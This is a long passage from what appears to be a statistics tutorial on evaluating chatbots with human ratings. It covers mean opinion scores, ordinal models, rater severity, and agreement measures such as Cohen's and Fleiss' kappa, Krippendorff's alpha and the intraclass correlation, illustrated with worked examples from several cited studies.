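| Chatbot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average opinion | MOS |
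|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 48 | 50 | 4.5 | 4.48 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 60 | 5.0 | 4.22 |

Raters have a higher opinion of chatbot B on average, yet B has the lower MOS. The scale has no grade above 5, so the most enthusiastic opinions of B raise its score no more than mild approval would, while the low opinions reduce it.

Defenders of averaging reply that a mean is easy to understand, that means and t-tests usually give sound results even when their assumptions don't quite hold, and that large differences will show up whatever the method. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, accept that simple methods may be enough for large differences but are concerned about small ones. They used statistical patterns from real ratings of computer-written text to simulate experiments comparing two systems, with three or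 ten ratings per text and 50, 100 or 500 texts per system. They analysed each experiment with both a model that treated the grades as equally spaced and an ordinal model. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect a real difference, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the other model did with 100.

That result probably overstates the advantage somewhat. Howcroft and Rieser generated the simulated grades with the same kind of ordinal model they recommend, so the model was bound to fit those grades well. Real raters may not behave as the model assumes.

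The model in question, called ordered probit, is a form of ordinal regression. It assumes that each rater has an opinion on a hidden continuous scale and that four thresholds divide this scale into five grades. If a chatbot's average position is μ and opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of grade *i* is

P(grade i) = Φ(τᵢ − μ) − Φ(τᵢ₋₁ − μ),

where τᵢ is the threshold between grades *i* and *i* + 1, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For the lowest grade the second term is 0, and for the highest the first term is 1. If the top threshold is at 1.8, a chatbot with μ = 0 gets a 5 from about 4% of raters, and one with μ = 1 gets a 5 from about 21%.

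The program estimates the thresholds from the data, so the grades need not be equally far apart. Researchers can add terms for harsh raters and difficult questions, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial with free software. If the spread of opinions is the same for every chatbot, as in the formula above, the mean and the model will give the same order for two chatbots, apart from chance. To detect reversals like the one between A and B, the model must also allow the spread to differ between chatbots. With so many quantities to estimate, twenty grades per chatbot, as in the Ericsson study, would leave the estimates very uncertain.

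The average opinion also may not be the right thing to compare. Eleven of the hundred raters gave chatbot B a 1 or a 2, and none gave chatbot A less than a 3. If the raters are engineers and the answers are instructions for configuring a network, many readers would prefer A even if B's true average were higher.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, regard this as the more basic problem. They argue that researchers should first check whether one set of grades is at least as good as the other at every point of the scale, which is called stochastic dominance. B has more 5s than A but also more 1s and 2s, so neither dominates, and comparing them by any single number is misleading. When one set dominates, any numbering that keeps the grades in order puts the same chatbot ahead. In the invented table for the Ericsson question, GPT-4's grades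 dominate Bard's, and Bard's dominate those of GPT-3.5 and LLaMA, so renumbering the grades in order can't change that ranking. GPT-4's lead over Bard is in doubt because there are few raters.

### Few raters, few questions and harsh raters

The interval for a single item reflects uncertainty about raters only. A study that wants to know how well a chatbot answers telecoms questions in general also has to allow for the choice of questions. If the same *r* raters grade a chatbot's answers to *q* questions, the variance of its average score is

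V(questions) / q + V(severity) / r + V(remainder) / (q × r).

V(questions) describes how much the quality of the chatbot's answers varies from one question to another. V(severity) describes how much raters differ in their general harshness. V(remainder) covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention or a strong opinion about one particular answer. The square root of the total is the standard error. With invented variances of 0.25, 0.16 and 0.49, it comes to:

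| Questions | Raters | Grades to collect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 0.12 |

With four questions, the first term is 0.0625 however many raters there are, so the standard error can't fall below 0.25. Increasing the number of questions to 40 with the original five raters reduces the standard error more than adding 995 raters.

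Pinson (2025), in *Video MOS vs Speech MOS*, describes the same limit in tests of video quality. More ratings of one video make the score for that video more precise, but estimating how a system performs on video in general requires more videos. Speech tests need less variety because recordings of different speakers and sentences tend to get similar scores. Her example is thirteen datasets used to test the same formula for predicting audiovisual quality. In those with only one or two scenes, the correlation between the predictions and the ratings ranged from 0.72 to 0.99, largely by chance. With five to ten scenes, the correlations were close together. Chatbot questions are probably more like videos than speech recordings, since a model may answer well about the layers of the 5G spectrum and still be wrong about a particular modem.

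We can use the Ericsson means to estimate how much the choice of questions matters. GPT-4's lead over Bard on the four questions was 0.2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.0 points, an average of 0.5. If the questions were a random sample of telecoms questions, the interval for that average would be 0.5 ± 0.84, using the multiplier *t* = 3.18 for four values. This interval includes zero, and it would be just as wide if a thousand experts had produced the same means. GPT-4's lead over LLaMA, at 2.2 ± 0.45, is much more secure. But the researchers chose the questions themselves, and three of the four were general ones, so even these intervals may be too narrow for other kinds of questions.

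Two raters can differ greatly in severity even when they have the same instructions. In *Beyond Belief*, a study of misinformation by Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), two people rated 180 passages written by language models. They judged how trustworthy each passage would seem to an average reader, from 1 to 5. One rater's grades averaged 3.53 and the other's 2.75, a gap of 0.78 points. The study also found that people trusted passages an automated grader had accepted more than those it had rejected, by 0.29 points, well under half the gap between the two raters.

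That comparison was possible because both people rated every passage. If one had rated only the accepted passages and the other only the rejected ones, the difference in their severity could have hidden or reversed the result. A study that gives each chatbot its own panel of raters has the same problem. When every rater grades every chatbot, a rater who takes a point off everything lowers all the chatbots' scores equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

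A harsh rater is not always harsher by the same amount across the scale. Kanaan and colleagues found that their two raters disagreed mainly in the middle and upper parts of the scale, so adding 0.78 to every grade from the harsher rater would not have made their grades match. The raters gave the same grade to only 46.1% of the passages. Two raters are also far too few for harshness and leniency to balance out. Adding raters makes the average more stable, and the statistics for several raters can show by how much.

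### Comparing and reporting scores

A chatbot with a MOS of 4.2 in one study is not necessarily better than one with 3.8 in another. The second study may have had harsher raters, harder questions or a stricter rubric. Raters also tend to spread their grades over the whole scale, so the same answer can score lower among excellent answers than among poor ones. A confidence interval does not account for these differences, because it describes the variation expected with similar raters under the same conditions. The safest way to compare two chatbots is to have the same people grade both on the same questions.

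ITU's recommendation P.800.2 describes the minimum information that researchers should publish with a MOS so that readers can interpret it correctly. It has separate clauses for scores from people and scores predicted by a formula. The video software company Fora Soft summarises the minimum as the method, the scale, the panel and the test conditions. It says these are needed because scores from separate experiments aren't directly comparable unless researchers designed the experiments to be compared. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) goes further and has a chapter on what researchers must report about how they designed the test, carried it out and analysed the data.

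In *Stuck in the MOS pit* (2023), Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues surveyed papers on computer-generated speech from two conference series in 2021 and 2022. Most papers did not report the labels on the scale, the size of its steps or the instructions to listeners. Many did not make clear whether listeners had rated how natural the speech sounded or its overall quality. Pieper and Voran add that many researchers report scores without any measure of how much the votes varied.

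For a chatbot study, details of the panel include the raters' qualifications, and details of the conditions include the questions, the prompt, the date and version of each model, and whether the raters saw a reference answer. The Ericsson paper gives much of this information. A table of its eighty individual grades would also have let readers calculate every interval and see which answers the experts disagreed on.

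## Agreement between two raters

The simplest measure of how well two raters agree is percent agreement, the share of items to which both gave the same grade. Suppose two engineers read the same 100 chatbot answers and mark each one correct or incorrect. Each marks 90 answers correct and 10 incorrect. They agree that 84 answers are correct and that 4 are incorrect, so their percent agreement is 88%.

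This figure overstates how well the engineers agreed. If each had failed ten answers at random without reading any, they would still have agreed on about 82 (81 passes and 1 fail). Two people who mark nearly everything correct will agree on most answers, even if they disagree about which ones are wrong.

The 88% also obscures how little the engineers agree about errors. Each marked ten answers incorrect, but only four of these were the same. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes how to calculate agreement for each category separately, by dividing the number of items that both raters put in the category by the average of the two raters' totals for that category. For the engineers, this gives 93% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. Percent agreement is a weighted average of these two figures, so it mostly reflects the larger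 category, although the smaller one is often what matters in a test of technical accuracy.

### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the American psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that allows for the matches expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance. The denominator is the largest value the numerator could have, because raters who always agreed would have an observed agreement of 1. For the two engineers, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which means they achieved a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

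To calculate chance agreement, we multiply the share of items the first rater put in each category by the share the second rater put there, then add up the products. Vanbelle and colleagues compare this to two people tossing weighted coins, each of which lands on "correct" as often as its owner says "correct". Real raters don't grade at random, so chance agreement is a baseline for comparison, not an estimate of how many matches were due to luck.

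Other versions of kappa estimate chance agreement with a fair coin, or with one weighted coin for both raters. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart traces, and all three versions give a kappa between 0.68 and 0.70. The choice matters more when most ratings fall in one category. A fair coin would give the two engineers a kappa of 0.76 instead of 0.33.

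As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. A value of 0 doesn't prove that anyone was guessing. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating chatbots that answer from documents, describes a test in which two people checked whether the documents supported each of 30 statements. One accepted all 30 and the other rejected one. They agreed on 97% of the statements, but chance agreement was also 97%, so kappa was 0. If both had accepted everything, kappa would have been undefined because the formula would have divided zero by zero.

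A kappa below 0 means the raters match less often than chance predicts. If each of them passes half the answers but they match on only 10%, kappa is (0.1 − 0.5) / 0.5, or −0.8. A value like this suggests a mistake in the procedure. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) point out in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* that one rater may have read the scale the wrong way round.

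Pairs of raters with the same percent agreement can have different kappas. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation* (Klatt, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a physiotherapist rated from 1 to 5 how much help patients needed with balance exercises, while the patients rated how hard the exercises were. The therapist's agreement was 56.5% with one patient and 56.4% with another, but the kappas were 0.32 and 0.42. These figures imply chance agreement of about 36% for the first patient and 25% for the second.

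### A worked example from fire-safety law

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested language models on South Korean fire-safety regulations. They collected 876 real questions from a government petition portal, together with the National Fire Agency's official answers. One of the models was GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, which also served as the automated grader. It compared each answer with the official one and marked it correct or incorrect. To check these marks, the researchers had people mark GPT-4o's answers as well. The results, as percentages of all answers, were:

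| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grader: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Automated grader: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 0.612 + 0.271, or 0.883. Chance agreement comes from the totals:

0.720 × 0.621 + 0.280 × 0.379 = 0.447 + 0.106 = 0.553.

Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), which is 0.74. The grader and the humans achieved about three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance.

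Kappa doesn't show which way the disagreements lean. Here the automated grader was stricter in twelve of the thirteen disagreements. GPT-4o would score 62.1% by the grader's marks and 72.0% by the human marks, a difference of ten points despite a fairly high kappa. With pass rates this far apart, the two can agree on at most 90.1% of the answers, which limits kappa to 0.78. Most of kappa's shortfall from 1 therefore comes from the grader's stricter standard rather than from scattered differences over particular answers.

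One disputed question was whether any places on an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The official answer was that an exemption for places with outside airflow might apply, and that the local fire station could advise on the details. GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt place, including places with outside airflow. The grader marked this answer incorrect, but the human marked it correct. Chae and colleagues think the grader tended to penalise answers for including details that a short official answer lacked. The human's mark is also questionable, because a reader would still have to work out which of the eight exemptions might cover the ramp.

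Two of the paper's authors provided the human marks, rating the answers independently with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. If each of them passed about 72% of the answers, they disagreed on roughly one answer in twenty. According to the paper, they didn't need specialised legal expertise because they had the official answers and the relevant legal texts. This made their task closer to comparing two texts than to judging a point of law. A high kappa doesn't show that the official answers were right, and two colleagues who have built a test together may agree more than strangers would.

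### Weighted kappa for ordered grades

Like Fleiss' kappa, Cohen's kappa ignores the size of a disagreement. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced the weighted version that the Persian dictionary study used. The two most common ways of setting the partial credit for grades *i* and *j* on a scale with *k* points are

linear credit = 1 − |i − j| / (k − 1),

quadratic credit = 1 − (i − j)² / (k − 1)².

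On a five-point scale, they give these credits:

| Gap between the grades | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The average credit then replaces observed agreement in the formula for kappa, and the average credit expected by chance replaces chance agreement.

The balance exercises show how much the weights matter. Klatt and colleagues had 1,658 pairs of therapist and patient ratings. The two ratings were equal in 966 pairs, one point apart in 587, two points apart in 97 and three points apart in 8. The average credits below are calculated from these counts, and the chance credits from the kappas in the paper.

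| Weights | Average credit | Chance credit | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Linear | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Quadratic | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Partial credit raises chance agreement as well as observed agreement, so weighting doesn't automatically increase kappa. It did here because most of the disagreements were small. The same ratings give a kappa of 0.42 or 0.74 depending on the weighting, which is the difference between "moderate" and "substantial" agreement on a common set of labels. Anyone who reports a weighted kappa therefore has to specify the weights.

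Statisticians don't agree on which weights are best. *Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019) urges caution with quadratic weights because they distort the distances between categories. *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* repeats a recommendation to use linear weights when reporting only one figure, while *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* advises reporting both when some disagreements matter more than others. Linear weights also have a drawback, because they assume equal steps between grades, as the mean does.

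Neither scheme takes account of what the grades mean. If a 3 means "a minor error" and a 2 means "an error that could damage equipment", two engineers who give these grades to the same answer disagree about something important, but quadratic weights give them 94% of full credit. Researchers can choose their own weights, and here they could give no credit when the two grades fall on either side of that boundary. They would need to fix the weights before seeing the ratings, because otherwise they could pick whichever produced the best figure.

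### Why correlation is not agreement

Some studies report the correlation between two raters' grades instead of kappa. Correlation measures whether the grades rise and fall together, which they can do without ever being equal. In this invented example, the second rater is always one point harsher:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 |
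| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |

The correlation is 1, and the percent agreement is 0. Cohen's kappa is −0.25, because chance would have produced some matches. Weighted kappa is 0.29 with linear weights and 0.68 with quadratic weights. Two raters who never give the same grade can therefore have a quadratic kappa that many readers would find respectable.

In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures in language research, James (2026) warns that correlation indicates association, not reliability in the strict sense. Correlation is still useful for ranking chatbots that both raters have graded, because the order doesn't change if one rater is harsher by a constant amount. But if a company plans to use any chatbot that scores at least 3, rater A would approve four of the five answers above and rater B only two. Reporting the raters' mean grades next to the correlation would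 show the difference in harshness.

### One rater grading the same answers twice

Researchers can also calculate percent agreement and kappa for a single rater who grades the same items twice, by treating the two sets of grades as if they came from two people. The result measures how consistent the rater is, which affects how much agreement with other raters to expect.

An engineer might mark a borderline answer correct on 80% of occasions and incorrect on 20%. Two separate grades from this engineer would match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A colleague with the same probabilities would also match the engineer 68% of the time, while one who would mark the answer correct on only 60% of occasions would match 56% of the time.

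In general, if the first rater gives an item grade *i* with probability pᵢ and the second does so with probability qᵢ, then

average self-agreement − agreement with each other = ½ × [(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …].

Because the right-hand side is never negative, two raters can't be expected to agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves. This assumes each reading is independent of the others. For kappa the limit is only approximate, because chance agreement can differ between the two comparisons.

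Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, measured how well experts agreed with their own earlier grades and with each other's. Five researchers in AI for chemistry graded an assistant that the drug company AstraZeneca uses to design molecules and plan how to make them. They graded its answers to 30 questions for completeness, relevance, clarity and keeping to its intended scope, with three possible grades for each. Five of the questions appeared twice, and the experts repeated their own grades 82% of the time, with an average weighted kappa of 0.69. The average weighted kappa between different experts was 0.59.

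A kappa of 0.59 looks less disappointing next to 0.69. Much of the disagreement between the experts seems to come from each expert's own inconsistency, and a smaller part from lasting differences of opinion. However, the experts regraded only five questions, and any who remembered their first grades would seem more consistent than they were. A longer gap between readings, such as the three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, reduces the effect of memory.

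Lasting differences were clearest in the grades for scope. One expert judged that the assistant had done too little in 13 of the 30 answers, while another thought so in only one. Granqvist and colleagues attribute this to different readings of the rubric. They also note that weighted kappa doesn't really suit this criterion. Its three grades were below target, on target and above target, and the outer two are opposite faults rather than the ends of a quality scale.

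Self-consistency can be much lower when the categories are hard to tell apart. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one reader repeatedly divided three ancient myths into sections and labelled each section's function in the story. The labels from different occasions agreed with a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. A second reader would probably not have matched them much better, even if both had worked carefully.

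High self-consistency makes agreement with others possible but doesn't guarantee it. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B, a small Meta model, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. The model gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times. But its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average scores from nine people and were 23 points higher on average.

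## Agreement among several raters

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, but a panel of five contains ten pairs. Researchers sometimes calculate a kappa for each pair and average the results, as the Persian dictionary study did when deciding which raters to exclude. For the invented grades on Ericsson's first question, the ten kappas range from 0 to 1 and average 0.45. Two of the experts gave identical grades throughout, and another two never gave the same grade. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, consider it better practice to use a single statistic for all the raters.

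### Fleiss' kappa from a table of counts

The American biostatistician Joseph Fleiss published such a statistic in 1971. It starts from the number of raters who gave each grade to each item. For the invented grades, the counts are:

| Chatbot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Bard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
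| LLaMA | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | |

Agreement on an item is the share of pairs of raters who gave it the same grade. If *n* raters grade item *i*, and nᵢ₁ of them give it the first grade, nᵢ₂ the second and so on, then

Pᵢ = [nᵢ₁(nᵢ₁ − 1) + nᵢ₂(nᵢ₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

For GPT-3.5, agreement is (1 × 0 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6, because the four experts who gave a 3 form six matching pairs out of ten and the one who gave a 2 matches nobody. For GPT-4, the three 4s form three matching pairs and the two 5s form one, so agreement is 0.4. The mean agreement over the four answers is 0.55.

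Chance agreement comes from the bottom row. Of the twenty grades, 25% are 2s, 25% are 3s, 35% are 4s and 15% are 5s. If raters chose grades at random in these proportions, two of them would match with a probability of

0.25² + 0.25² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.27.

The last step is the same as for Cohen's kappa:

κ = (0.55 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.38.

A kappa of 0.38 is only "fair" agreement on the most common set of labels, although no two experts differed by more than one point on any answer. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the grades. If every 5 in the table became a 1, kappa would still be 0.38, even though GPT-4 would then have three 4s and two 1s, a serious conflict.

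Artstein and Poesio explain that Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi is an older statistic that calculates chance agreement from both raters' pooled grades. In the earlier coin comparison, the raters toss the same weighted coin for pi and separate ones for Cohen's kappa. In Artstein and Poesio's example, two people label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information. They agree on 70, but one labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40. Scott's pi is 0.341 and Cohen's kappa is 0.348. Pi is never higher than Cohen's kappa, and the two are equal when one rater uses each category as often as the other does.

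Pooling makes Fleiss' kappa suitable for studies in which different people grade different items, as long as every item gets the same number of ratings. But it also means that kappa does not depend on who gave which grade. In the invented table, expert E's grades average 4.0 and expert A's average 3.0. Shuffling the five grades for each answer among the experts would remove this pattern without changing kappa.

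### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead of agreement, and it can take account of how far apart two grades are. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Krippendorff's alpha is interpreted the same way as kappa. For interval data, the disagreement between two grades is the square of their difference, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a three-point gap as 9.

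In the invented table, experts who disagree always differ by one point. Four of the ten pairs of experts disagree about GPT-3.5, so the average disagreement is 0.4. The averages for GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The observed disagreement is the mean of all four averages, 0.45.

The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two of the twenty grades, whichever answers they belong to. Twenty grades form 190 pairs:

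| Two grades | Number of pairs | Squared difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 2 and 4 | 35 | 4 | 140 |
| 2 and 5 | 15 | 9 | 135 |
| 3 and 4 | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| 3 and 5 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 and 5 | 21 | 1 | 21 |
| Total | 190 | | 416 |

The average is 416 / 190, or 2.19, so alpha is 1 − 0.45 / 2.19, or 0.79. The experts disagreed about a fifth as much as would be expected by chance. These grades look fairly reliable by alpha, despite a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38, because a one-point gap counts as minor in alpha. Real studies show the same effect. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.687 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.519 for three people's grades of a university chatbot's correctness.

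Using squared differences assumes that the steps between grades are equal. For ordinal data, Krippendorff measures the distance between two grades by how many of the study's ratings lie between them, plus half of the ratings at each of the two grades. This gives an alpha of 0.83 for the invented grades. If all different grades are treated as equally far apart, as for nominal data, alpha is 0.41.

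A report should therefore name the distance as well as the statistic, because even "ordinal alpha" is ambiguous. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021), a paper on software for calculating alpha, lists the plain squared difference as the distance for ordinal data, which makes neighbouring grades equally far apart. Krippendorff uses that distance for interval data.

The nominal alpha of 0.41 is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa because the two calculate chance agreement differently. Fleiss' formula allows a grade to be paired with itself, while alpha pairs each grade only with the other nineteen. The difference shrinks as the number of ratings grows.

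For two raters and nominal data, alpha is therefore Scott's pi with a correction for small samples. Krippendorff's first example shows that it differs from Cohen's kappa, although James writes that the two are mathematically equivalent in this case. In the example, two observers sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. One observer uses the second category twice and the other uses it four times. Alpha is 0.095, Cohen's kappa is 0.091 and Scott's pi is 0.048. For the 100 utterances, alpha is 0.344, kappa is 0.348 and pi is 0.341.

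### Missing ratings and single items

Experts on a panel may skip questions outside their specialty or run out of time. Alpha can still use every item with at least two ratings. It averages the disagreements within each item and weights the items by their number of ratings, so an item with three ratings counts for less than one with five. An item with a single rating is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with.

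If expert E had not graded LLaMA's answer, alpha would use the other nineteen grades and rise from 0.79 to 0.84. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every item, so the usual solution is to discard LLaMA's answer, including the four matching grades from the other experts. Kappa would then fall from 0.38 to 0.30.

*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) tested Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha on simulated ratings. With complete data, the two statistics were nearly identical in all 81 scenarios. The researchers then deleted ratings at random in three scenarios. With half the ratings missing, the average error in alpha stayed below 1%, while Fleiss' kappa was more than 20% too low on average.

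Alpha's advantage is less certain when ratings are not missing at random. In the example above, alpha rose because the missing grade was the one that differed from the other four. If experts tend to skip the answers that are hardest to judge, alpha will make the panel look more reliable than it is.

A single item can also have a large effect on alpha in a small study. Krippendorff's main example has twelve items and four observers, who gave one item four different values. Hughes calculated a nominal alpha of 0.74 for these data, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 1. Without that item, alpha was 0.86.

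Hughes calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the items in the study and seeing how much the statistic varies. The bootstrap procedure that Krippendorff recommended produced 95% intervals that were much too narrow. They contained the true value only 74% of the time in Hughes's simulations, and Zapf and colleagues found a median coverage of about 60%. Both papers instead resample whole items, keeping all the ratings of an item together.

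### The intraclass correlation

Kappa and alpha measure how well individual grades agree, but a MOS is an average of several grades. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can measure the reliability of either a single grade or the average. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between items. The rest comes from differences between raters and from inconsistency in their grading.

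Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, describe six forms. The simplest, called one-way, compares two quantities. The between-items mean square measures how far the items' average grades lie from the overall average. The within-item mean square measures how far individual grades lie from their own item's average. With *n* items and *k* raters,

between = k × sum of (item mean − overall mean)² / (n − 1),

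within = sum of (grade − item mean)² / [n(k − 1)].

The invented answers have means of 2.8, 4.4, 4.2 and 2.2, and the overall mean is 3.4. The squared distances add up to 3.44, so the between-items mean square is 5 × 3.44 / 3, or 5.73. Within the items, the squared distances add up to 3.6, and dividing by 16 gives 0.225. The reliability of a single rater's grades is

ICC = (between − within) / [between + (k − 1) × within] = (5.73 − 0.225) / (5.73 + 0.9) = 0.83.

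The reliability of the mean of all five raters' grades is

(between − within) / between = (5.73 − 0.225) / 5.73 = 0.96.

The single-rater ICC is close to the alpha of 0.79 for the same grades. As Hughes explains, alpha with squared differences estimates the one-way ICC. The two figures differ here because their formulas use slightly different estimates of the total variance, which matters when there are only four items.

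### Why an average can be more reliable than its parts

The Spearman–Brown formula, which two British psychologists published separately in 1910, links the two ICCs. If a single rater's grades have a reliability of *R*, the mean of *k* raters' grades has a reliability of

kR / [1 + (k − 1)R].

With *R* = 0.83 and five raters, this is 4.15 / 4.32, or 0.96. The formula also predicts how much a larger panel would help:

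| Reliability of one rater | Mean of 2 | Mean of 5 | Mean of 10 | Mean of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Raters who agree only modestly can still produce a reliable average, because their individual errors partly cancel out. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested this on 353 word pairs that language researchers have used for two decades. Thirteen people had originally rated how similar the words in each pair were, and researchers use only the average of those ratings. The reliability was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of all thirteen.

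Wong and Paritosh also repeated the collection twice, with thirteen new ratings per word pair each time. The alpha between the two rounds was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for the averages. The Spearman–Brown formula closely predicted this improvement from two ratings per word pair. A pilot with two raters can therefore help researchers decide how many to recruit, although the estimate will be rough if there are few items.

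The formula assumes that raters make their errors independently, so it doesn't hold for a misconception that they share.

A reliable average is also a poor guide to what any one person will think. Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study in which thirty observers rated how warm people seemed. The mean ratings had a reliability of 0.90, but the author drew conclusions about single observers, whose ratings had a reliability below 0.30. A company could make the same mistake by assuming that an answer with a high MOS will satisfy almost every customer. Shrout and Fleiss recommend reporting the reliability of the mean and of a single rater together in such cases, as do Wong and Paritosh.

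An ICC also depends on how much the items differ. The invented grades have a high ICC largely because two of the chatbots are clearly better than the other two. If the study had included only GPT-4 and Bard, the same experts' grades would have an ICC of −0.14 for a single rater, because the two averages differ by less than we would expect from the spread of grades within each answer. The reliability of 0.96 means that the five experts can separate good answers from poor ones, but not that they can separate GPT-4 from Bard. The confidence intervals calculated earlier didn't separate those two either.

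### Which form of the ICC to use

The one-way form suits studies in which each item has its own set of raters. When the same people grade everything, researchers can calculate how harsh each rater is and choose whether to count those differences as error. Two-way forms do this. For the invented grades, the results are:

| Form | One rater | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | 0.83 | 0.96 |
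| Two-way, consistency | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The absolute-agreement form counts differences in raters' harshness as error, while the consistency form does not. As with correlation, consistency is enough for ranking chatbots that the same panel has graded, but not for applying a pass mark. Absolute agreement also matters if different raters will later grade different answers and a company will combine their scores.

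The choice of form can matter much more than it does here. In an example from Shrout and Fleiss, four judges rate six people and differ greatly in harshness. The three forms of the ICC give 0.17, 0.29 and 0.71 for one judge, and 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91 for the mean of four. To interpret a report of "ICC = 0.71", a reader needs to know which form was used and whether the value is for one judge or the mean of several.

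Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating all three single-rater forms. If they are nearly equal, raters don't differ systematically and the one-way form is adequate. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some raters are harsher than others and the one-way form can mislead. In the invented table, the gap between 0.83 and 0.91 reflects the one-point difference between expert A's and expert E's average scores.

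### The Ericsson kappa again

Soman and Ranjani report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.316 "across 16 categories (4 questions for 4 models)". In Fleiss' terms, these are sixteen items, and the categories are the five grades. This is probably a slip in wording, but readers can't check the calculation without the individual grades.

Assuming that Soman and Ranjani calculated their kappa of 0.316 in the usual way, the published means imply that at least some of their experts were two or more points apart on at least one answer. If no two experts had differed by more than one point on any answer, each mean would allow only one set of five whole-number grades. A mean of 4.2, for example, would have to be four 4s and a 5. Kappa for all sixteen answers would then be 0.47.

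It isn't possible to tell how serious those disagreements were. The two invented sets of grades below both match all sixteen published means and give a kappa of 0.316. The sets differ on eight answers, and on the other eight the grades in both are as close together as the means allow.

| Answer | Mean | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question 1 | 2.8 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 |
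| GPT-3.5, question 3 | 2.8 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 |
| GPT-3.5, question 4 | 3.4 | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 |
| Bard, question 1 | 4.2 | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 |
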